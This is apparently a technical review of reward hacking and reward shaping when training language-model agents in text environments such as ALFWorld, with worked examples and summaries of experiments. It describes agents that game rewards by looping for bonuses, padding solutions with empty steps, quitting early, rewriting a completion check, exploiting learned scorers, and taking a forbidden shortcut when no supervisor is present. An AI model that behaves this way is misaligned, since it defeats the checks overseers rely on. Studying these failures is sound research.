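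The coin agent earned no reward, so its failure was not reward hacking, which would have earned it a high one. A household agent could fail in the same way if every hot apple in training went into the fridge. When told to put a hot apple on the table, the agent might put it in the fridge. A completion reward would not prevent this, because during training an agent pursuing the wrong goal earns as much as one pursuing the right goal.

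Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from gaming, in which the reward function gives a high value to bad behaviour. In the apple task, an agent would be tampering if it rewrote the completion check to always return 1. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. An ALFWorld agent has little opportunity to tamper because it can send only text commands to the game, while an agent that can edit files on the computer running the check has far more opportunity.

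Over-optimising a learned reward model is another special case, in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. It can happen over several turns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talked with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score a reward model gave its replies. The score kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. The model had learned habits such as asking several questions at once. A process reward model has this weakness too, but a completion check does not, because it is a fixed program.

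These definitions all concern what an agent learns from its rewards. A model can also exploit a flaw in a task it first encounters after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this deployment-time specification gaming. Training may cause this behavior, but researchers have to measure it separately from reward hacking during training.

### Forms that need several turns

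An agent that acts over many turns can exploit when and how often it receives a reward, as well as what the reward is for.

The simplest way to hack the reward is to repeat a rewarded step. If picking up the apple earns a bonus each time, the agent can take it from the table, put it back and take it again until its 30 turns run out. Whether this yields more reward than finishing the task depends on the size of the bonus and the discount.

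An agent may also delay completion. Suppose it gets a small reward for every turn in which it holds a hot apple. Putting the apple in the fridge ends the attempt and stops the rewards, so the agent gets more by waiting until the last possible turn. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in simple grid worlds, where agents given a positive reward at every step failed to learn the tasks and always ran to the time limit.

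Penalties can have the opposite effect. If the agent loses reward every turn and is unlikely to find the apple, its best action may be to write "done" immediately. In the same grid-world experiments, negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an attempt. Where an attempt could also end in failure, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards. Fei and colleagues let their agent stop at any time, so penalizing each turn would be risky in their setup.

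Even an ideal agent can have these incentives. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, in a known environment, such an agent avoids actions certain to cause termination if its rewards are non-negative and seeks them if its rewards are all negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour.

Reward hacking is hardest to spot when the agent uses early turns to set up a later reward. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot does this when it makes a mess to earn reward for cleaning it up. In the apple task, if the designers added a bonus for every item of food put in the fridge, the agent could first take out the egg and the potato, which earns nothing, and later put them back for the bonus. Each action looks harmless by itself. MONA, a training method that scores actions without counting the rewards that follow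 from them, targets this form of reward hacking.

A completion reward removes the incentive for the first three. The agent receives it only once, so repetition adds nothing. A late success gets no more reward than an early one, and an agent that gives up gets 0, the same as one that keeps trying and fails. Preparation can still increase the reward if the agent can set up a state that the completion check wrongly accepts.

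### Four hard cases

An agent that opens every cabinet and drawer in order shows little knowledge of where apples are kept. If people want only a hot apple in the fridge, each success is genuine and the agent is not hacking the reward. If they also care about time, the completion reward is only a proxy for what they want. A methodical agent that succeeds 95% of the time in 28 turns then has a higher completion return than one that succeeds 90% of the time in ten, though many people would prefer the quicker agent. This difference in ranking is enough to make the completion reward hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it.

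Finding the apple by luck is not hacking either. The lucky agent did complete the task, and the formal definitions compare average returns, so a single attempt cannot show whether an agent is hacking. Luck can still make an agent look better than it is. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an object to collect and walked straight onto it. More generally, Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a check on outcomes gives the same score to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented justification, which matters if designers want good reasoning as well as completed tasks.

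An agent that falsely reports finishing a task earns no completion reward, so the false report is a mistake or a way of giving up, not a hack. It would be a hack if the reward depended on the agent's own report, because claiming success would then earn the same reward as achieving it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents that decide when a long job is finished, and treats the stopping rule as a form of reward specification.

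Whether exploiting a simulator quirk counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers want the simulator for. If ALFWorld lets an agent put a large pot in a small microwave, this doesn't matter to designers who only want a high score, but it does if they want plans that work in a real kitchen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the term "model exploitation" for cases where one policy is better in the simulator and another is better in reality. It proves that one can construct a matching case of reward hacking for every such case.

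Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but accept that the distinction is fuzzy. They describe early experiments with the battle game StarCraft II in which agents trained without reward shaping seemed to be learning to win because they had learned to run outside the area where the training program controlled them. The game's competent built-in player then took over and fought for them. The reward for winning was accurate, but the researchers wanted the agents to do the fighting, so they fixed the area's boundary.

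### When a completion reward is safe

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that a completion reward is unhackable if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The rankings match when people care only about finishing the task and the completion check correctly recognises a finished task. If people also care about time or the state of the kitchen afterwards, the rankings differ, and some change of policy will raise the completion rate while making the result worse for them. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that a reward for one narrow task is always hackable when used as a stand-in for people's broader values.

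How much harm this causes depends on what the agent can do. ALFWorld has no command for breaking a plate, so an agent there can do little that people would regret while completing a task. A robot trained on the same reward in a real kitchen could knock plates off the counter on its way to the fridge and still receive the full reward of 1.

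## Reward shaping: when an added reward changes the best behaviour

Designers add rewards besides the one for task completion mainly to help a model learn tasks it almost never completes. They also add them to encourage things the completion check doesn't measure, such as speed or a readable layout.

Four kinds of added reward are common. A milestone reward is given for a step towards completing the task, such as picking up an apple the task requires. A per-turn penalty lowers the total reward for attempts that take more turns. A format or tool-call bonus is given for output that a program can parse. A learned score comes from a second model trained to rate the quality of a whole attempt or of each turn.

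In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey rewards for length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. One length penalty applies only to responses over a threshold length and grows with the excess. They describe shaping as working "without substantially altering the optimal policy". This is the aim, but most of these rewards don't guarantee it. Yang and colleagues also warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

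### Early failures

Researchers ran into this problem long before language-model agents. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. They rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

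Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can repeat this until it has gained more than 100, without ever reaching the goal.

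Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer. The designer rewards the robots for getting the ball as well as for scoring, and the reward for touching the ball builds up until it outweighs the reward for goals. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that some well-known failures of shaping come from the mathematical form of the added reward, and they found a form that avoids them.

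### A bonus for picking things up

Suppose an agent has 30 turns for the apple task, and the designers add a bonus of 0.1 for every successful "take" command, with no discount. The agent has learned that apples are usually on the table, so it can go there, take the apple, heat it in the microwave and put it in the fridge, all in seven turns. It can also keep taking the apple and putting it back until the turns run out, for 15 takes in total. Or it can stop repeating this after its twelfth take, on turn 24, and complete the task on turn 29.

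| Behaviour | Turns | Completion reward only | With 0.1 per take | With 0.1 per take and −0.05 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes directly | 7 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Loops and never finishes | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Loops, then finishes | 29 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.75 |

With the bonus, the best of these behaviours still completes the task but takes four times as long, so the completion rate alone would not reveal a problem.

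A smaller bonus only partly solves the problem. With a bonus below about 0.07, finishing directly earns more than looping without finishing. But looping and then finishing earns more than finishing directly at any size of bonus, because the extra takes carry no penalty. If the bonus is above one third, the agent does best by never finishing. A discount factor of 0.95 does not remove the incentive to stall either. At that discount, with a bonus of 0.1, finishing directly is worth 0.83 and looping first is worth 0.93.

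The bonus does more harm when the agent is weak. An agent that leaves the loop at turn 24 gives up three more takes, worth 0.3 in total. If it has less than a 30% chance of finishing the task from there, it earns more on average by looping to the end.

Comparing attempts within a group can then push training in the wrong direction. Suppose four of five attempts loop without finishing and one finishes directly. Each looping attempt gets a reward of 1.5 and the successful one gets 1.1, so their advantages are +0.50 and −2.00. With the completion reward alone, the successful attempt would have had an advantage of +2.00.

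### A penalty that rewards quitting

A penalty of 0.05 per turn cancels the reward gained from the loop, because the penalties for the two turns in each cycle add up to the reward for one take. With any larger penalty, finishing directly is the best of the three behaviours.

However, the penalty creates a different problem for an agent that often fails. To see it separately, drop the bonus and keep the penalty. Completing the task in eight turns is then worth 0.60, failing after 30 turns is worth −1.50, and writing "done" on the first turn is worth −0.05. If $p$ is the agent's chance of success, trying beats quitting only if

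$$0.60\,p - 1.50\,(1-p) > -0.05,$$

which requires $p$ to be above 0.69. If a success takes 20 turns instead of eight, the agent needs a 97% chance.

Fei and colleagues' model started with a success rate of 31%, so training under this penalty would favour quitting, and an agent that quits never gets the successes it needs to improve. A penalty of 0.01 lowers the threshold for an eight-turn success to about 24%. An average task would then be worth attempting, but the unseen two-object tasks would not, since the untrained model completed only 17.6% of them. No single penalty suits an agent whose success rate varies this much between tasks.

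### Rewards built from a potential

Ng and colleagues' solution starts from a potential function, $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. In the apple task, the potential could be 0.1 while the agent is holding the apple and 0 otherwise. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the designer adds the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof consists of adding up $F$ over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$:

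$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (the sum telescopes). If the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the attempt starts, not on what the agent does, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that in tasks that never end, the final term goes to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

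With no discount, the agent gains 0.1 for taking the apple and loses 0.1 for putting it back, so the loop now adds nothing to its return. The agent also loses the 0.1 when it puts the apple in the fridge to finish the task. Finishing therefore returns 1 whether or not the agent loops first, and looping without finishing returns 0, the same as under the completion reward alone.

The factor $\gamma$ in the formula matters when rewards are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.95$, taking the apple adds 0.095. Putting it back one turn later subtracts 0.1, which discounts to 0.095, so the two cancel. If the designer left $\gamma$ out of the formula, taking the apple would add 0.1, and the agent would again gain from looping, by 0.005 per cycle.

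Klassen applies the same repair to the bicycle by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4, so going forward and back totals −2, as it did before the designer added any reward.

Potential-based shaping keeps all policies in the same order, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires to rule out reward hacking. This holds even when the potential is inaccurate, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) can use a model to estimate how close a state is to the goal. A bad potential can slow learning, but it cannot make a policy that completes fewer tasks earn more than one that completes more.

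Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, converted rewards meant to encourage exploration into potential-based form. In two grid worlds, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, though they were much less sensitive to changes in scale. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates of its return and on the rewards in the environment. Adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing which states have higher potential.

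The ideal potential for each state would be the best policy's expected return from that state. With a completion reward and no discount, this is its chance of success, so each command would immediately earn the resulting change in that chance. Designers do not know these chances in advance, so they approximate them. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent had to collect four flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal. They based the potential on the remaining distance, which they estimated from the number of flags already collected. This shows that a milestone can be written as a potential.

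### Why other added rewards have no general guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change of this type can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless it only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number or adds a constant.

With no discount, if an added reward is not a difference of potentials, there are two routes between the same pair of states that collect different totals from it. One can then design a task where the route that collects less of the added reward is better under the original reward, but by less than the difference between those totals, so that adding the reward makes the other route the best choice.

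The converse is a claim about at least one environment, not all of them, so a particular bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial because its proof needs an assumption about which transitions are possible.

Suppose the agent gets 0.1 only the first time it picks up the apple. The task can't be completed without the apple, so a policy that always succeeds also always collects the bonus and remains the best. But the bonus can change how weaker policies rank. One agent finds the apple in half of its attempts and always finishes from there, for an average return of 0.55. Another finds the apple every time but completes only 46% of its attempts, for an average of 0.56. The second agent scores higher, although it completes fewer tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that one-time milestones prevent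 rewards from accumulating but can still change which trajectories an agent prefers.

Rewarding a milestone that the task does not require can change which policy is best. For example, a ScienceWorld agent might melt a substance 90% of the time with the stove and 95% of the time with another heat source. If completing the task earns 1 and turning on the stove earns an extra 0.1, the average return is 1.00 with the stove and 0.95 with the other heat source, so the best policy uses the less reliable method.

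### What carries over to language-model training

The theorem assumes the designer can compute a potential for each state, but a household agent sees only part of the state. A potential based on the latest observation would still telescope, but it would often miss earlier progress, such as heating the apple. A better potential uses the whole trajectory so far, or the simulator's stored state, which the training program can read even though the agent cannot. Bahrpeyma treats potentials based on beliefs or on progress through a plan as fixed functions of an enlarged state, so the original theorem covers them.

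The potential of the final state needs more care, because every attempt in these environments ends after a limited number of turns. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with a potential of 0 and can reach two endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first ending gives a reward of $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second gives $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

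Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move. This does not work, because the same imbalance can occur one move earlier. His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, including when the agent runs out of turns. An agent holding the apple when the attempt ends on turn 30 therefore loses the 0.1 it received for picking it up. The same state keeps its normal potential if it occurs in the middle of another attempt. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, likewise found that limiting the number of steps biases this kind of shaping.

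*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for language-model agents. If the number of steps is fixed, there is no discount and the final potential is zero, the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant. But all the potentials are zero in the paper's experiments, so the agent learns only from the quality of the finished task.

A further limitation of Fei and colleagues' method is that potential-based shaping has no effect on training. The method gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so only the attempt's total reward matters, and shaping changes that total by $-\Phi(s_0)$. All five attempts start from the same state, so their totals change by the same amount. Subtracting the group's mean removes this change, and the standard deviation is unaffected. If all five attempts fail, their rewards are still equal and the group still provides no signal.

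To learn from such a group, the method would need to give some failures more reward than others. This would be a graded outcome reward, and the theorem does not guarantee that adding one leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a learned score for reasoning. When training assigns one advantage to a whole response, the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. This total differs between responses only because the final potential is not zero, as in Grześ's example.

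An older result helps explain why the guarantee is of so little use here. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied agents that keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. He proved that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to those estimates before training starts, so shaping gives the agent a head start. A method that compares only whole attempts keeps no such estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

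Potential-based shaping can help a method that credits single turns. If each turn is judged by the rewards that follow it, the shaped total from turn $t$ onwards is the completion reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. From a state with a potential of 0.8, success counts as +0.2 and failure as −0.8. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses differences in potential to compare actions in ALFWorld, but it puts them into the advantage instead of the reward and does not claim that the best policy stays the same.

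### Which dense rewards the hacking argument reaches

The argument against added rewards is strongest when an agent can collect them repeatedly, as with a bonus for every "take" action or, less obviously, for every well-formed tool call. If completing the task earns 1 and each call earns 0.01, an agent that finishes in eight turns earns 1.08, while one that first makes 22 pointless calls earns 1.30. Per-turn penalties can cause the opposite problem by making quitting the best choice for an agent that is still learning.

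The argument also applies to dense rewards that a language model writes as code, unless the designer restricts their form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, use general dense rewards that the theorem does not cover, so a mistake by the language model can change the best policy. It recommends using the model's output as a potential or explaining why a more general reward is necessary. The same choice exists for a process reward model. An agent can gain from inflated scores if the designer adds them directly to its reward, but not if the designer treats them as a potential that returns to zero at the end of the episode and adds only the differences in that potential.

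ScienceWorld's subgoal credit is close to the safe form. If the agent receives each change in its score as reward, the score acts as a potential, and looping through the same states earns nothing. However, the agent keeps its partial credit when it fails, so a policy that always reaches a score of 0.7 and never finishes earns more than one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise scores 0. The designer could fix this by subtracting the accumulated credit at the end of every attempt and giving a reward of 1 for completion.

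TextWorld's progress reward has the same weakness at the end of a failed attempt. It can also let an agent gain reward by looping, if every command that shortens the remaining solution earns a reward of 1 and every command that lengthens it gets a penalty of 1, regardless of the number of steps removed or added. A command that added three steps would then lose 1, and the three commands needed to recover would earn 3, for a net gain of 2. Making each reward proportional to the change in the number of remaining steps would remove this gain.

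Potential-based rewards are therefore an exception to the premise that any added reward invites hacking. But they would not have helped Fei and colleagues, whose method cancels them out. To affect their training, an added reward would have had to change the five attempts' totals relative to one another, and Ng and colleagues' theorem would then not have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same.

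## Experiments in which agents exploited denser rewards

An agent in training will learn to exploit an added reward only if it comes across a way to do so that earns more than its current behaviour. When an agent gets a high reward but poor results, the designers may have written a bad rule, a learned scorer may be wrong about behaviour outside its training data, or the agent may never have tried anything better. These problems need different remedies, since more exploration cannot fix a bad rule.

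### A learned scorer in ALFWorld

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a clear case of an agent exploiting denser rewards in ALFWorld. Its method, AgentPRM, trains an agent on scores for individual turns. The agent, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, completed 64.9% of unseen tasks after imitation learning. It then went through three rounds of training, each with three stages.

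In the first stage, the agent makes thousands of attempts, several at each task, and the completion check determines which succeed. A program groups the attempts that took the same action after the same history and averages their returns to get a target score for that action. If ten attempts begin identically and then heat the apple, and eight succeed, the target is 0.8 (ignoring any discount). In the second stage, another three-billion-parameter model, the process reward model, learns to predict these targets. In the third, the agent writes two replies at a point saved from an earlier attempt, the process reward model scores both, and training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. A drift penalty keeps the agent close to its version from the previous round, whose behaviour the process reward model has learned from.

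The target is the agent's chance of completing the task, so the scores conflict with completion only where they are wrong. The scores are often noisy because few histories recur exactly, so many targets rest on one attempt. The agent does not play the game during the third stage, so the completion check cannot correct a mistaken score until the next round.

With a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising, so a developer who watched only that reward would have kept the worse agent. The two rewards are therefore hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is not hacking if the base policy is the imitation-trained model, because the agent's 70% success rate is still above that model's 64.9%.

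Choudhury checked whether an ensemble of scorers, each trained on a different part of the data, would disagree when the agent strayed into unfamiliar behaviour. Disagreement would have provided a warning sign without measuring the success rate, but all the scorers' scores kept rising.

Retraining the scorer worked better. In each round, the scorer learned from the latest agent's attempts and their actual results, and the success rate rose to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. (The 91.0% that Fei and colleagues list for AgentPRM comes from sampling 16 replies at every turn and using the highest-scoring one.) A learned dense reward can therefore be useful in the same environment where an agent exploits it, provided that training stops in time and the scorer is updated. How much data this takes is unclear, because Choudhury reports 10,000 attempts per round for the main results in one place and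 70,000 in another.

Another run, limited to 10,000 attempts, was less stable. The success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the scores. To steady it, Choudhury brought in a reference policy $\mu$ that completed 65% of tasks, and trained the scorer on the target

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the agent's own estimated return after an action, and $A^{\mu}$ is how much the action improves on the reference policy's expected return. Training then improved steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. $A^{\mu}$ has the form of a potential-based reward, with the reference policy's expected return as the potential. But Choudhury added it to an estimate of the whole future return rather than to the reward for one turn, so Ng and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The comparison also favours the shaped run,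 because the estimates for the reference policy came from 70,000 additional attempts.

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a learned turn-level score in a household environment. Because Choudhury did not train the same model on the completion reward alone, it does not show that the agent would have done better without such a score.

### Padding in mathematical reasoning

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had earlier made the comparison missing from ALFWorld, using mathematical problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a process reward. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and the process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step of the solution.

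| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test set (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer plus process reward | 11.16 |
| Same, with clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Same, with differences between scores | 30.68 |
| Same, with both remedies | 31.44 |

The 11.16% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further in later passes. The model had learned to follow its solutions with a long series of empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, these steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. At 0.13 each, the rewards for 39 such steps total more than the reward for a correct answer.

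The scorer had rated the real steps in that solution above 0.9, much higher than the empty ones. Much of the problem came from the rule for combining the scores, which added them up although none could be negative. Under that rule, even a perfect scorer would have avoided the problem only by giving every useless step exactly zero.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. The second rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. As in potential-based shaping, most terms cancel when the rewards are summed. The total process reward is then the first step's score, which is at most 1, so padding the solution earns nothing. With both remedies, accuracy was 0.86 points higher than with the correct-answer reward alone, so most of the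 benefit came from undoing the harm. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable, and in their tests on artificial solutions, repetition could still earn more reward than a correct solution.

Limiting the total reward doesn't help if the scorer is wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with each of two scorers, using process rewards alone and problems from the AIME competition. The reward was the rating of the last step with one scorer and the lowest rating of any step with the other, so neither total grew with the number of steps. The trained models still earned rewards above 0.9 with an accuracy below 4%. One learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions, while the other wrote so little that the scorer could find few errors. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style.

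These problems are very hard for a model of that size, so the low accuracy is not evidence that training made it worse at mathematics. It does show that a high score no longer indicated a correct solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a seven-billion-parameter model, where training ended in empty, nonsensical or one-step answers that received high scores. This took substantially longer to happen with one scorer than with another that differed only in how it was trained, so the weakness varies in degree.

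### Retraining a scorer without a completion check

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes counselling experiments that used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences between replies. During training on single replies, the reward model's score rose throughout, but the result on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

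The researchers' experiment with a simulated patient ended in the same decline, despite conversations of several turns in which the reward model had access to the earlier replies, which might have exposed such a habit. The decline occurred even though the reward was averaged over the replies, which gave the agent no reason to prolong the conversation.

They also retrained the reward model, adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a good reply with one that showed a habit the agent had exploited. The agent exploited the retrained model as well, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so test accuracy gave little indication of how easily an agent could exploit the model.

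Retraining probably worked better in ALFWorld because the completion check supplied reliable new results. The counselling researchers had no such check and selected good replies partly by the old reward model's ratings. They also retrained only once, while Choudhury repeated the process in rounds.

Revising the reward during training was more successful. Every five steps, another language model examined a sample of replies for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote penalties for them. The final benchmark result was then 3.84 instead of 3.39. Adding terms to the reward reduced hacking here, which contradicts the premise that every added term makes hacking worse.

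### A rule that pays for going nowhere

A reward can fail even when a fixed rule computes it, rather than a learned scorer. In Boat Race, one of Çağatan and Zhao's text grid worlds, the agent should complete laps of a small circuit. It gets visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden reward measures its progress around the circuit. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with group-normalised advantages, using four attempts per group and at most 50 moves per attempt. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not mention laps.

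The trained models stepped onto an arrow tile, stepped back and repeated this until the attempt ended.

| Environment and model | Visible reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

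An agent that completes laps can earn a hidden reward of about 50, so a result near 0 is poor, though still better than the models' results before training. Training improved both rewards, the hidden one much less, so the figures do not support the paper's broader statement that optimising the visible reward fails to improve the hidden one. The 14B runs also stopped before they had fully converged.

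Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models settled on the loop before they had tried a lap. The reward rule is more to blame than this suggests. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an untrained model that did complete laps, earned a hidden reward of 48 but a visible reward of only 24. A trained model would have gained about two points of visible reward by switching from the loop to laps, so even one that discovered laps would have had little incentive to prefer them. Rewarding only completed laps would distinguish them from the loop, provided the agent sometimes completed one.

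In Absent Supervisor, the visible reward can favour the wrong behaviour. The agent can take a short path through a forbidden area or a longer path around it. The hidden reward always includes a punishment for the short path, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. Without the supervisor, even an agent that had explored both paths thoroughly would choose the short one.

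This explains why several attempts to improve exploration failed. A prompt encouraging the model to look at unexplored areas delayed the exploit, but the model returned to exploiting after finding the shortcut. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference, and neither did GiGPO, a method that gives credit to individual actions. Çağatan and Zhao also gave the model a bonus for less predictable word choices, but a small bonus changed nothing and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

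The researchers tested the prompts and the longer history only in Absent Supervisor, and GiGPO only in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the same changes would help in Boat Race. The missing instruction also limits the comparison with ALFWorld, where the prompt includes the agent's goal.

### Dying early and failing to explore

In Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. The visible and hidden rewards are the same, so the agent cannot raise one by lowering the other. Still, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Each move lowers the reward by 1 and entering the water ends the attempt, so drowning quickly loses less reward than wandering. The models also failed to distinguish water from the goal, probably because both end the attempt.

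The 14B model averaged −2.1 before training, about what an agent would score if it drowned after two moves. Wandering for all 50 moves would score −50, and a good attempt scores about 45. With these figures, an agent that either reaches the goal or wanders until time runs out does better than one that drowns only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$45p - 50(1-p) > -2,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 51%. An untrained agent is far from that. One of three 14B runs did find the goal and scored about 45. The best policy under this reward is the intended one, so the problem is how a weak agent learns from it.

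Distributional Shift, another of the grid worlds, suggests that a large penalty for dying could prevent the failure. It also penalises each move, but stepping into lava carries an additional penalty of about 50, so the agent gains nothing by dying early. Training succeeded there at every model size. The layouts differ in other ways too, but a penalty for moves is not enough by itself to cause the failure. Rewarding only task completion would also remove the incentive to drown, but the agent would learn nothing until an attempt reached the goal.

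Choudhury found that encouraging exploration helped in ALFWorld. In the first round of AgentPRM, the agent peaked at 73.9%. With the same scorer and starting agent, adding an instruction to try different strategies raised the peak to 84%. Starting half of the training examples from situations that an expert had reached also raised the peak, to 82%. Exploration helped here because actions that led to success still generally scored higher. In Absent Supervisor, exploration led the agent back to a shortcut that the reward favoured.

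### Added rewards in recent agents

Researchers still add rewards in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent must buy a product matching a description. In ALFWorld, *From History to State* (2026) gives the agent 3.0 for completing the task, 1.0 for advancing to the next subgoal and 0.5 for a correct placement, and subtracts 0.01 per turn. It also gives smaller bonuses for searching, such as 0.05 for opening a suggested container.

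The search bonuses apply only to a new container or a new type of location, so the agent can't collect them by repeatedly opening and closing the same cabinet. The placement bonus could be riskier in tasks with two objects, depending on how the program tracks progress. If the program gave the bonus for every placement, the agent could put the first object in place, take it out and put it back, gaining 0.48 every two turns. Seven repetitions would earn more than the completion bonus. The turn penalty is small enough to be fairly safe. If success takes eight turns and failure takes 30, trying has a higher expected reward than quitting at once whenever the chance of success is above about 9%, even without the progress bonuses.

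*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties instead of bonuses. The agent writes a strategy at the start, then judges its own actions and loses reward for those that neither follow the strategy nor advance the task. It also loses reward for badly formatted or overlong replies. The agent could judge itself leniently, but that would only spare it a penalty. The seven-billion-parameter agent completed 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 84.2% of WebShop tasks, so the penalties did not prevent it from learning to do the tasks.

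In another ALFWorld experiment, *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a 14-billion-parameter model to rate each of the agent's turns three times, as either helpful (+1) or unhelpful (−1). The reward was the average of these ratings plus the result of the whole attempt, +1 for success or −1 for failure. The model rated only 47% of turns correctly, yet the agent's success rate on unseen tasks rose from 44.9% to 59.3%. Training this model alongside the agent raised its accuracy to 52.4% and the agent's success rate to 61.8%.

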